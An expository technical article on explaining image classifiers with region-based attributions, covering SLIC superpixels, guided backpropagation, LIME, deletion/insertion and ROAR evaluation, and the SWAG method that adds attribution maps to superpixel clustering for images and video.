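# Image segmentation that uses both appearance and model importance to explain classifiers

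## Superpixels, attribution maps and region explanations

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as goldfish, unicycle or black swan. A user cannot tell from the scores alone which parts of the picture they depended on. Explanation methods try to identify those parts, and many do so by dividing the picture into regions and giving each region one number for its importance. The regions usually come from an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels, also called segments. This grouping normally does not depend on the classifier.

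Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2021), in *SWAG*, warn that superpixels built from colour and position may split an important region that a single superpixel would represent better. Suppose a classifier recognises a black swan by its head, where a red bill meets black feathers. The strongest colour edge in the head is between the bill and the feathers, so a segmentation that follows colour will put the bill in one segment and join the black of the face to the neck in another. No segment then corresponds to the head, so no region score measures the head's importance.

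*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of the opposite fault, in explanations of a classifier that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. Many pages in the collection carry a printed identification code that gives the type away, and earlier studies had found that classifiers lose accuracy when something covers the code. On one page, a standard superpixel algorithm merged the small code with the paper around it, and the code did not stand out in the explanation. When the researchers kept the same classifier but drew the regions around the printed text, the code came out as the most important region on the page.

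*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that superpixels in photographs become unusable when one object partly covers another or when the image is noisy, because noise changes the sizes of the superpixels and therefore the areas that an explanation marks as relevant.

### The partition and the scores

A region explanation involves two separate choices. One is the partition, which assigns every pixel of the image to exactly one of $K$ segments $R_1, \dots, R_K$. The other is the rule that gives each segment its region score. A simple rule starts from an attribution map $M$, an array that holds a score for each pixel's importance to the model's output for one class, and takes the mean over the segment:

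$$E_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|} \sum_{p \in R_i} M(p)$$

The partition affects the result even when the attribution map is perfect. Suppose the swan's bill covers 60 pixels and its face another 60, all with attribution 1, and the colour segment that contains the face also includes 120 pixels of neck with attribution 0. The bill's segment scores 1, while the face's segment scores 60/180, or one third. A user would conclude that the classifier relies much less on the face than on the bill, although the map gives both the same importance. A segment drawn around the whole head would have scored 1.

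Telnoff and colleagues call segmentation "not a neutral preprocessing step" because it determines how many regions there are to score and which part of the image is removed when one is hidden.

Hartley and colleagues argue for using regions because they make explanations easier to read. A map with a separate score for every pixel is precise, but a single pixel is too small for a person to interpret. Methods that read importance off the last convolutional layer of a network give coarse explanations, because they work on a grid of 14 × 14 or even 7 × 7 cells. Superpixels are between these two in size, and the user can choose how many there are.

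### Gradient attribution maps and guided backpropagation

The cheapest attribution maps come from gradients. The image goes forward through the network once, which produces the score for the class in question. The method then works backwards from that score, layer by layer, with the chain rule of calculus, until it has the derivative of the score with respect to every input value. Training a network uses the same backward pass, except that training starts from the error and not from a class score. Each pixel has three colour values and so ends up with three derivatives. Hartley and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value:

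$$M_{i,j} = \max_c |M_{i,j,c}|$$

A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. The value measures sensitivity near the given image and may not match the effect of removing the pixel entirely.

Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass handles ReLUs (rectified linear units), which most of these networks contain. A ReLU passes a positive input on unchanged and turns a negative input into zero. Here $x$ is the input a ReLU received in the forward pass, and $R$ is the signal that reaches it in the backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early source of gradient maps for image classifiers, compares the ordinary gradient rule with that of an older visualisation method, the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. The gradient rule lets $R$ through where $x$ was positive, while the deconvnet rule lets $R$ through where $R$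 itself is positive, regardless of $x$. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, introduced guided backpropagation as a new variant of the deconvnet approach that lets $R$ through only where both $x$ and $R$ are positive. The formulas in the table come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), and the right-hand columns apply them to four cases.

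| Rule | Signal passed back | $x=2$, $R=3$ | $x=2$, $R=-3$ | $x=-1$, $R=3$ | $x=-1$, $R=-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\mathbb{1}[x>0] \cdot R$ | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | $\max(0, R)$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $\max(0, \mathbb{1}[x>0] \cdot R)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient in the second case. A negative signal there is evidence that the unit lowers the class score, but the method discards it at every ReLU. The signal that reaches the image is no longer the derivative of anything, and researchers dispute how much it still reflects the trained model.

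### How SLIC draws segments

SLIC, short for Simple Linear Iterative Clustering, is the superpixel algorithm that most of the work on this topic either uses or modifies. It describes each pixel by five numbers, $[l, a, b, x, y]$. The first three give the colour in the CIELAB system, where $l$ is lightness and $a$ and $b$ place the colour on a green–red and a blue–yellow axis. The other two are the pixel's coordinates. SLIC then runs a local version of k-means clustering on these descriptions, and Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, breaks it into four steps:

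1. Place $K$ cluster centres evenly across the image.
2. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre, where "nearest" combines colour and position.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the pixels assigned to it.
4. Repeat the assignment and the update until the clusters settle.

Between pixel $j$ and centre $i$ the colour distance and the spatial distance are both ordinary straight-line distances:

$$d_c = \sqrt{(l_j-l_i)^2 + (a_j-a_i)^2 + (b_j-b_i)^2}$$

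$$d_s = \sqrt{(x_j-x_i)^2 + (y_j-y_i)^2}$$

These have different units, so SLIC divides each by a scale before it combines them:

$$D' = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2}, \qquad w_s = \sqrt{N/K}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels in the image. The spatial scale $w_s$ is the side length each segment would have if all $K$ were equal squares. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and 300 segments, this is about 12.9 pixels. A segment can reach at most $2w_s$ from its centre, which keeps the segments compact and the algorithm fast. The colour scale $w_c$ is adjustable and was set to 10 in the original SLIC paper.

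Although $w_c$ and $w_s$ are called weights in the literature, they appear in the denominator, so a larger value *reduces* the influence of its signal. For example, raising $w_c$ from 10 to 20 halves the colour term.

Suppose a pixel at the edge of the swan's bill lies 5 pixels from a centre on the black face, at a colour distance of 40, and 15 pixels from a centre on the bill with exactly its own colour. With $w_c = 10$, the distance to the face centre is $\sqrt{4^2 + 0.39^2}$, about 4.0, and the distance to the bill centre is about 1.2, so the pixel joins the bill even though that centre is three times as far away in the image. With $w_c = 40$, the distance to the face centre falls to about 1.07 while the distance to the bill centre stays the same, so the pixel joins the face. Colour-based segments can therefore cross a colour edge, but only because of closeness in the image, which is as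 unrelated to the classifier as colour is.

No term in $D'$ depends on the model, so SLIC produces the same segments of the photograph for two classifiers that rely on entirely different parts of the swan, and for a network with random weights. Segments computed from the image alone are called appearance-only segments.

### How LIME scores segments

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) scores segments without using the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, represent the image as a string of ones and zeros with one digit per segment, where 1 leaves the segment as it is and 0 greys it out. LIME draws many such strings at random and records the classifier's output for each corresponding image. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the digits, giving more weight to samples closer to the original image. Each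 segment's coefficient is its region score. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of segments and estimates coefficients only for those. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) lists the LIME software's default settings as 50 segments and 1,000 samples, and objects that the greyed-out samples are unrealistic images.

LIME usually segments images with Quick Shift, which also groups pixels by colour and position, so its segments are also based only on appearance. LIME cannot distinguish the effects of parts within the same segment, however many samples it draws. It can only turn the swan's face on or off together with the piece of neck in the same segment. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a more general version of this limit with the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The presence or absence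 of superpixels cannot explain that prediction because the tone covers the whole image.

### Deletion, insertion and ROAR

The usual standard for judging which partition gives better explanations is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on rather than what looks plausible to people. Earlier evaluations often compared the highlighted area with a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) objected in *RISE* that this measures agreement with the person. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a faithful explanation should highlight the road, but comparing it with a box around the car would count that as an error. The paper proposed the deletion and insertion scores to evaluate explanations by the model's responses instead.

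The deletion score is computed by removing pixels from the image, most important first, and running the classifier again after each step. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A lower score is better, because the probability drops sharply early on if the explanation gives the highest ranks to the pixels the output depends on. For a region explanation, every pixel takes the importance score of its segment. Hartley and colleagues set 1,792 pixels to zero at a time, one twenty-eighth of a 224 × 224 image.

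The insertion score instead starts from an image without the evidence, adds pixels back in order of importance and takes the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. The starting image can be a plain canvas, but Petsiuk and colleagues used a heavily blurred copy of the original because pixels pasted onto a plain canvas create sharp outlines. A classifier might well mistake an oval patch on grey for a balloon, for example. They did not use blurring for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

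Deletion and insertion scores can disagree about the same explanation. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that maps that pick out important areas sharply score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps, which include secondary evidence, score better on insertion. It prefers deletion because the images in the early steps stay close to the original, whereas insertion in its set-up starts from a pure black image. This matters when comparing segmentations because smaller segments can pick out smaller areas, so a method may lower its deletion score by being more precise as well as by explaining the model better.

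Both scores have a more basic problem. An image with holes in it is unlike the images the classifier was trained on, so the class probability may fall because important pixels are missing or because the classifier handles unfamiliar images badly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, without using any explanation. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. A network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was evidently still there.

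Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (Remove and Retrain). They computed an attribution map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked fraction of pixels in each image with the average colour. They then trained a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeated this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks at each level. A steep fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method, because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, so unfamiliarity with the alterations is unlikely to explain the fall.

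They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information, using a reversed ranking that put those 4 last. Removing inputs in that order without retraining made accuracy fall quickly, as if the ranking were good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

Besides taking computing time, retraining means that ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that accuracy may hold up when the image contains redundant information. If a swan's head is removed, for example, a new network can learn to recognise the body. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that processing an attribution map afterwards, in ways that cannot add any information about the model, often improves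 its ROAR result. They trace the effect to a bias in favour of blurry masks. Averaging a map over segments also smooths it, so when a region explanation beats a pixel map on ROAR, the smoothing may be part of the reason.

### Importance-aware segments

Importance-aware segments have boundaries that depend at least partly on an attribution map or another signal from the model. Any region-based explanation uses the model to score regions, so model-dependent scores alone do not make segments importance-aware. LIME's segments are appearance-only because it fixes them before running hundreds of altered images through the classifier.

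One can test whether segments are importance-aware by swapping the classifier for another while keeping the image and all settings the same. If the boundaries can never move, the segments are not importance-aware. The text boxes on Telnoff and colleagues' scanned pages therefore do not qualify, however well they worked, and neither do the segments that users can draw by hand in *LIMEcraft*. The two SWAG variants that feed an attribution map into SLIC's distance qualify, but the basic form, which averages the map over ordinary SLIC segments, does not. XRAI partially qualifies because it merges appearance-only segments by importance, so the model influences which segments are joined, but the outline of each one still comes from the image.

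The swan example shows the intended benefit of using the attribution map in segmentation. If the map is high on both the bill and the face and low on the neck, the segmentation can keep the head together and separate it from the neck, even though the colour does not change there. However, while an error in the map distorts only the region scores when segments are based on appearance alone, it can also move the boundaries when segments depend on the map.

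## Adding model importance to superpixel clustering

SWAG grew out of an attempt to make LIME faster, and its earliest version kept LIME's Quick Shift segments. In *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2019) replaced LIME's 1,000 runs of the classifier with an attribution map, which takes at most one forward and one backward pass to compute. They scored each segment by summing the map's absolute values inside it.

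The researchers tried nine kinds of map. Some were gradient maps, including guided backpropagation. Others came from Grad-CAM, which weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, adds them together and stretches the result over the image. To compare the rankings, the researchers removed segments from ImageNet photographs, highest score first, until the classifier got the image wrong. Better rankings need fewer removals. With VGG16, a standard convolutional network, a random order required removing 34.5% of the segments, and guided backpropagation required 11.4%. LIME required 11.2% with 75 samples and 6.9% with its usual 1,000. With the newer ResNet50, guided backpropagation required 14.9%, between LIME with 50 samples (15.8%) and LIME with 75 (13.5%).

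Hartley and colleagues also checked how often their low-compute method picked the same top segment as LIME with 1,000 samples. For VGG16, guided backpropagation did so on 45% of the images, compared with 51% for LIME with 75 samples. This measures agreement with LIME rather than with the classifier, but the aim was to approximate LIME. They concluded that their method performed about as well as LIME with 50 to 75 samples. It needs little computation but still falls well short of LIME with 1,000 samples.

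### From scoring segments to drawing them

Computing scores faster does not correct misplaced segment boundaries, so Hartley and colleagues turned to the segmentation itself in *SWAG* (Superpixels Weighted by Average Gradients). They hypothesised that segments would better match how the model uses features if an attribution map helped to draw them, with boundaries between areas of high and low importance as well as between colours.

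The method builds on SLIC instead of Quick Shift. Hartley (2021) explains why in *An Investigation into Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that covers the method at greater length. SLIC is easy to extend because a new signal only needs another entry in the list of numbers that describes each pixel. Other researchers had already added texture and depth this way. Unmodified SLIC also gave better explanations. Hartley scored three segmentation algorithms using the same attribution map and roughly similar segment counts. On ResNet50, SLIC reached a deletion score of 0.119 with an average of 235 segments per image, compared with 0.142 for Quick Shift with 246 segments and 0.127 for the Felzenszwalb algorithm, which XRAI uses, with 215.

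The thesis also lists control over the number of segments as an advantage of SLIC. Quick Shift produced from 40 to 3,688 segments per image at that setting, while SLIC produced from 10 to 289. Quick Shift was also slower, taking 0.78 seconds per image compared with 0.06 for SLIC.

### The importance term

The full method has five steps:

1. Compute the guided-backpropagation map $M$, keeping the largest absolute value of the three colour channels at each pixel.
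2. Rescale $M$ to run from 0 to 100, which puts it on roughly the same scale as the CIELAB colour values. The rescaled value at a pixel is $g$.
3. Append $g$ to SLIC's description of the pixel, which becomes $[l, a, b, x, y, g]$.
4. Run SLIC's clustering with a distance that includes $g$.
5. Give each segment the mean of $M$ over its pixels as its region score.

The attribution distance between pixel $j$ and centre $i$ is the absolute difference between their values:

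$$d_g = \sqrt{(g_j - g_i)^2} = |g_j - g_i|$$

It joins the colour and spatial distances under the square root:

$$D' = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2}$$

The new scale $w_g$ works like the other two, so a larger value weakens the attribution term. For images, Hartley and colleagues chose $w_c = 20$ and $w_g = 8$ by grid search. This value of $w_c$ gives colour half its usual influence.

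The attribution map now helps to draw the segments as well as score them. K-means clustering groups pixels with similar descriptions, which include $g$, so pixels in the same segment tend to have similar attributions and their mean represents each of them better. This addresses the dilution in the swan example. Once the neck pixels are in a different segment, the score of the face rises without any change to the map.

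SLIC still limits the size of a segment. The method starts from $K = 300$ centres, and on a 224 × 224 image no segment can reach further than $2w_s$, about 26 pixels, from its centre. A small head can fit into one segment, but a head that fills half the picture will be split into many, however uniform its attribution is. Hartley and colleagues describe 300 as a good balance between accuracy and the ability to locate objects, and Hartley explains in the thesis that it was chosen by looking at the results.

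### Three variants

The name SWAG covers three versions of the method, and all of them score segments by the mean of the same guided-backpropagation map. They differ only in the signals that draw the boundaries:

| Variant | Signals in the clustering | Type of segment |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | colour and position | appearance-only |
| SWAG I+G | colour, position and attribution | importance-aware |
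| SWAG G | position and attribution | importance-aware |

The letters stand for image and gradient. The thesis writes the basic version as SWAG I, for image only.

SWAG G drops the colour term from the distance:

$$D' = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2}$$

Without the colour term, SLIC treats the attribution map as a greyscale photograph. The image then affects the boundaries only through the network's response to it. Where the map is flat, as it may be over a large patch of sky or water, $d_g$ is close to zero and SLIC assigns pixels to centres by position alone. The segments there form a plain grid and may cut across visible objects that don't stand out in the map. SWAG I+G keeps the colour term partly to prevent this, so that segments still follow things a person would recognise, such as a bird's beak.

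### A worked example

For example, a pixel on the black face of the swan might have two cluster centres nearby. Centre A, on the neck, is 6 pixels away and nearly the same black ($d_c = 5$), but its attribution is very different ($d_g = 40$). Centre B, on the red bill, is 10 pixels away and a very different colour ($d_c = 40$), but its attribution is nearly the same ($d_g = 4$). With 300 segments, $w_s$ is again about 12.9.

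Plain SLIC with $w_c = 10$ gives

$$D'_A = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{5}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{6}{12.9}\right)^2} \approx 0.68, \qquad D'_B = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{40}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{10}{12.9}\right)^2} \approx 4.07$$

so the pixel joins the neck. SWAG I+G with $w_c = 20$ and $w_g = 8$ gives

$$D'_A = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{5}{20}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{6}{12.9}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{40}{8}\right)^2} \approx 5.03$$

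$$D'_B = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{40}{20}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{10}{12.9}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{4}{8}\right)^2} \approx 2.20$$

and the pixel joins the bill. Two things changed between these calculations, because colour became weaker and attribution came in. The same pixel under some other settings separates their effects:

| Clustering | $w_c$ | $w_g$ | Distance to A (neck) | Distance to B (bill) | Pixel joins |
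|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SLIC | 10 | none | 0.68 | 4.07 | A |
| Plain SLIC | 20 | none | 0.53 | 2.14 | A |
| I+G | 10 | 10 | 4.06 | 4.09 | A |
| I+G | 10 | 8 | 5.05 | 4.10 | B |
| I+G | 20 | 8 | 5.03 | 2.20 | B |
| G | none | 8 | 5.02 | 0.92 | B |

Weakening colour alone leaves the pixel with the neck, as the second row shows. Adding attribution at the same scale as colour also leaves it there, but by a margin of only 0.03. Strengthening attribution slightly, from $w_g = 10$ to $w_g = 8$, moves the pixel to the bill even with colour at its usual influence. Halving the influence of colour as well widens the gap between the two distances from about 0.9 to 2.8.

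The clustering then repeats, so early assignments affect later ones. When face pixels join centre B, the next update moves the centre's colour from red towards black. This reduces the colour distance from B to the remaining face pixels, so they can join more easily. The centre's attribution is also an average over its pixels, so it stays high as long as the added pixels are important too. The bill and the face can therefore grow into one segment despite their very different colours.

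### Pooling rules

The 2019 method summed the attributions in each segment, whereas SWAG takes their mean. In the supplement to *SWAG*, Hartley and colleagues compared eight ways of turning the attributions into one region score. They measured each by its deletion score on ImageNet, where lower is better:

| Pooling rule | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| Minimum | 0.095 | 0.119 |
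| ℓ2-norm (root of the summed squares) | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| Standard deviation | 0.097 | 0.124 |
| Variance | 0.097 | 0.124 |
| Sum | 0.099 | 0.124 |
| ℓ1-norm (sum of absolute values) | 0.099 | 0.124 |
| Maximum | 0.100 | 0.125 |

The mean scores best, though the minimum ties with it on ResNet50, and the best and worst scores differ by only 0.008 on one network and 0.006 on the other. The table's eight rows are also not all independent comparisons. The sum and the ℓ1-norm are equal because the map has no negative values. The variance and the standard deviation get the same deletion score because the score depends only on the order of the segments, and both put them in the same order.

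The maximum can rank segments badly. Suppose one segment of 200 pixels has a single pixel with attribution 100 and zeros elsewhere, while another has 60 at every pixel. The maximum ranks the first segment higher, so the deletion test removes 199 useless pixels before it reaches the second. The mean gives the two segments 0.5 and 60, so it ranks the second higher. Hartley notes in the thesis that the comparison omits the median, and expects it would have done badly because guided-backpropagation maps are sparse, with few high values.

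The sum had been the best rule in 2019, and the change of test probably explains most of the reversal. A sum favours large segments. A segment of 1,000 pixels with an average attribution of 0.1 has a sum of 100, so it outranks a segment of 100 pixels with an average of 0.8, whose sum is 80. The 2019 test counted the segments it had to remove, so removing a large segment counted the same as removing a small one. The deletion score counts pixels, so removing a large segment counts for more, which favours a rule that divides by area. The sum was also a natural choice for imitating LIME, whose coefficients estimate the effect of removing a whole segment.

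The table's scores for the mean come from basic SWAG, which forms segments by appearance alone. The choice of rule should matter less when segments are also based on importance, because the importance values within each segment are similar, so their mean, minimum and maximum are close.

### Computing cost

SWAG needs one forward pass, one backward pass and one run of SLIC. Hartley and colleagues timed it against other region methods on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. The times are averages in seconds per image:

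| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SWAG G | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| SWAG | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SWAG I+G | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 5.80 | 4.76 |
| RISE | 13.19 | 17.48 |
| XRAI | 31.10 | 30.57 |

The slow methods, including LIME, run the network many times. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with the deletion and insertion scores, covers the image with random masks, using 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. XRAI computes its attribution map from two starting images with 100 passes each, and then uses six separate segmentations of the photograph. Hartley ruled out XRAI's kind of map for SWAG because it requires repeated passes.

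Making the segments importance-aware added no measurable time, since SWAG and SWAG I+G took equally long. Both need the attribution map anyway, and the extra term in the distance takes little computation. SWAG G was faster because SLIC processed one channel instead of three.

The running times reflect the hardware and software of the time, but the difference in the number of passes does not depend on the machine. The size of the advantage over LIME does depend on LIME's settings. In the 2019 paper, Hartley and colleagues explained 16-frame video clips with C3D, a network that recognises actions, and gave LIME only 50 samples. LIME then took 1.0 second per clip and their method 0.13 seconds, excluding segmentation in both cases. SWAG also needs the network's gradients to compute its map, so it cannot explain a classifier behind a web service, as LIME can using only the outputs.

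### Segments that extend through time

Repeated passes take more computation on video than on images, and methods such as Grad-CAM lose temporal detail. C3D, for example, takes 16 frames but reduces them to two time steps by its last convolutional layer. An explanation from that layer has to stretch each step over eight frames, so it cannot follow movement within them.

The 2019 paper had already run SLIC on a clip as a single block of pixels and scored the resulting volumes. *SWAG-V* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a video version of all three SWAG variants. Its segments are three-dimensional superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that can extend across several frames. If a hand moves to the right, its segment can move with it. Guided backpropagation gives an attribution for every pixel in every frame, and the same mean rule combines these into one region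 score for each volume. Running the image version on each frame separately would produce an unrelated segmentation for each of the 16 frames.

The published distance formula is the same as the one for images. It has colour, spatial and attribution terms but no separate scale for time, so users cannot directly change how long segments last without also affecting their width.

Hartley and colleagues start SWAG-V with 120 segments per clip, because 300 might be too fine for frames of 112 × 112 pixels, which are smaller than the usual photograph. They chose 120 because it gave the lowest sum of the deletion score and one minus the insertion score. A clip of 16 frames has 200,704 pixels, so an average segment contains at least about 1,670. A cube of that size would be about 12 pixels wide and span about 12 of the 16 frames.

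Long segments can dilute importance over time, just as large segments dilute it over space. Suppose a segment covers the same area in each of 12 frames, and its attribution is 0.9 in the one frame the network relies on and zero in the others. Its region score is then 0.9/12, or 0.075, in all 12 frames. Colour and position alone give the clustering no basis for separating the important frame, because the object looks the same throughout. The attribution term in the I+G and G versions can separate it, because $g$ jumps between that frame and its neighbours. For the combined version, Hartley and colleagues use $w_c = 20$ and $w_g = 9$, nearly the same balance as for photographs.

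In the paper's example clips of capoeira and sheep shearing, the segments from the gradient-only version looked noisy and ran into each other. The two versions that use colour followed the moving limbs and the clippers more smoothly. These are impressions from a few clips, but they are consistent with how the versions work. An object's colour usually changes little between frames, while a gradient map can flicker.

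SWAG-V took between 0.26 and 0.74 seconds per clip, depending on the variant and which of two action-recognition networks it explained. The combined version was the slowest. EP-3D, a method that learns a smooth mask over the clip by running the network about 2,000 times, took 75 seconds on one network and 124 on the other.

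## Why colour and importance are hard to balance

SWAG I+G combines a colour distance and an attribution distance under one square root, although they have no common unit. CIELAB is designed so that equal distances look like roughly equal colour differences to the human eye, while an attribution measures how strongly a pixel affects the class score. Neither definition determines how large a difference in attribution should count the same as a given difference in colour. The weights on the two distances therefore have to come from a test of the finished segments, and a different test may give different weights.

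SLIC has a milder form of the same problem, in balancing colour and position. The supplement to *SWAG* notes that SLIC's developers chose $w_c = 10$ partly by checking how well the segment boundaries followed outlines drawn by people. Nobody can draw outlines of the regions important to a network's prediction, so Hartley and colleagues tuned SWAG I+G by its deletion score instead.

Only the ratios between the three scales matter. Doubling $w_c$, $w_s$ and $w_g$ together halves every distance and leaves each pixel with the same nearest centre. Since the number of segments fixes $w_s$, raising both $w_c$ and $w_g$ makes position more influential. In Hartley's example, a photograph of a clock, setting both to 20 makes the segments squarer, though they still follow the colour edges. With a lower $w_c$, the segments also follow slight changes of shade along the clock's wooden side. With a lower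 $w_g$, they form around areas of high attribution instead of following colour edges.

The balance also shifts with the number of segments. Reducing the number of segments from 300 to 150 on a 224 × 224 image raises $w_s$ from 12.9 to 18.3, which weakens position relative to colour and importance. Weights that work well for one number of segments may not suit another.

### How one extreme pixel weakens the importance term

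Rescaling the attribution map to 0–100 only roughly matches it to the range of the colour values. Two attributions can differ by at most 100, while pure blue and pure green are more than 250 apart in CIELAB. A bigger problem is that the largest value in the map sets the scale for all the others.

Suppose the raw attributions around the swan's head are 0.90 at a pixel on the face, 0.50 at the cluster centre on the neck and 0.94 at the centre on the bill. If the map runs from 0 to 1, rescaling turns these into 90, 50 and 94. The face pixel then differs by 40 from the neck and by 4 from the bill, as in the earlier worked example, and joins the bill. Now suppose a single pixel elsewhere in the image has a raw attribution of 10. Rescaling sets that pixel to 100, which reduces the three values to 9, 5 and 9.4 and leaves every other pixel at 10 or below.

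The colours and positions are the same as before, with $w_c = 20$:

| Map | $w_g$ | $d_g$ to neck | $d_g$ to bill | Distance to neck | Distance to bill | Pixel joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme pixel | 8 | 40 | 4 | 5.03 | 2.20 | bill |
| One extreme pixel | 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 2.14 | neck |
| One extreme pixel | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.13 | 2.15 | neck |
| One extreme pixel | 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 | 5.03 | 2.20 | bill |

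One pixel has moved the boundary back to the colour edge, although the network's response to the swan is the same. Reversing this requires a $w_g$ of 0.8, far below the smallest value in Hartley and colleagues' search, which was 4. Dropping the colour term does not reverse it. In SWAG G with $w_g = 8$, the distances become 0.68 to the neck and 0.77 to the bill, so the pixel again joins the neck because of its position.

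Dividing every attribution by ten hardly affects the region scores, because the order of the segments stays the same. The scale of the attributions causes problems only for importance-aware segments, where the same $w_g$ gives attribution a strong influence on one photograph and almost none on another. Guided backpropagation is prone to this problem because its maps have few high values.

Hartley and colleagues describe only the rescaling. A common remedy for skewed data would be to cap the map at, say, its 99th percentile before rescaling. This would affect about 500 of the 50,176 pixels, but the map could no longer distinguish between pixels above the cap. Replacing each attribution with its rank would remove the skew entirely but would also enlarge meaningless differences. Two patches of sky with attributions of 0.001 and 0.002 might end up far apart in rank, and the clustering would then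 draw a boundary between them.

### The search on photographs

Hartley and colleagues tuned the two weights on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs sorted by breed, with ResNet50 as the classifier. They tried values from 4 to 20 for each weight, on either side of SLIC's default of 10, and got the best deletion score at $w_c = 20$ and $w_g = 8$. The main paper gives the step size as 2, which makes 81 combinations, while the supplement gives it as 4, which makes 25. Both grids contain the chosen pair, so the discrepancy only affects how finely they searched.

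In the supplement's charts, the deletion score varies by roughly 0.01 across the colour weights with $w_g$ fixed at 8, but by only about 0.001 across the attribution weights with $w_c$ fixed at 20. The search therefore gives fairly clear evidence for weakening colour, but much less for preferring $w_g = 8$ to its neighbours. One likely reason the attribution weight has so little effect is that a large difference in attribution outweighs position at any of these settings. A $d_g$ of 40 contributes 5 to the distance at $w_g = 8$ and still 2 at $w_g = 20$, whereas position contributed only 0.46 and 0.77 in the swan example.

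The best colour weight, $w_c = 20$, was the largest value in the grid. Increasing $w_c$ weakens the colour term, and as $w_c$ grows without limit, SWAG I+G becomes SWAG G. The score was still improving as colour faded, so the search found no optimum for $w_c$. Hartley and colleagues chose the limit of 20 beforehand because they did not want the segments to "detach" from the image. In the thesis, Hartley adds that a weaker colour term would have brought SWAG I+G too close to SWAG G.

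The amount of colour to keep was not set by the deletion score, which alone would have led to even less. Hartley and colleagues take the trend to mean that a segment explains a region better when it can extend over the natural boundaries in the image. That interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on the same metric that was used to select the weights.

### How many segments to use

The number of segments raises the same difficulty, because deletion scores improve as segments get smaller. Hartley reports the following for basic SWAG, where lower is better:

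| Segments requested | Average obtained | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 153 | 0.099 | 0.128 |
| 300 | 235 | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| 400 | 328 | 0.086 | 0.113 |

If every pixel had its own segment, the explanation would be the guided-backpropagation map, which has a deletion score of 0.051 on VGG16 and 0.074 on ResNet50. Someone who cared only about the deletion score would therefore not use segments. The reason to use them is readability, which the deletion score does not measure.

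The main paper looks for a compromise between deletion and weak localisation. To measure weak localisation, Hartley and colleagues keep the part of an explanation above a threshold, draw a box around it and count the result as correct if the box overlaps enough with one that a person drew around the object. Weak localisation got worse beyond 200 to 300 segments, while deletion kept improving. This supports using about 300 segments, but the choice then depends partly on agreement with a person's box, which is a poor guide to faithfulness.

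In the later paper on SWAG-V, Hartley and colleagues write that the number in the original method was optimised for deletion without regard to insertion. This is hard to reconcile with the table, since deletion alone would have favoured 400 over 300. It also conflicts with the thesis's account that the number was chosen by eye.

### Deletion against insertion on video

For SWAG-V, Hartley and colleagues replaced the deletion score with a criterion that includes insertion:

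$$J = \text{deletion} + (1 - \text{insertion})$$

A lower $J$ is better. The weights were tuned on Kinetics 400, a collection of clips showing 400 kinds of human action, using the action-recognition network R(2+1)D and 100 segments per clip. A coarse search tried 5, 10 and 20 for each weight. Both metrics tended to be better with a high $w_c$ and a low $w_g$, which give colour a weak influence and attribution a strong one. A finer search tried $w_c$ values of 18 and 20 with $w_g$ values from 8 to 12, and $J$ was lowest at $w_c = 20$ and $w_g = 9$.

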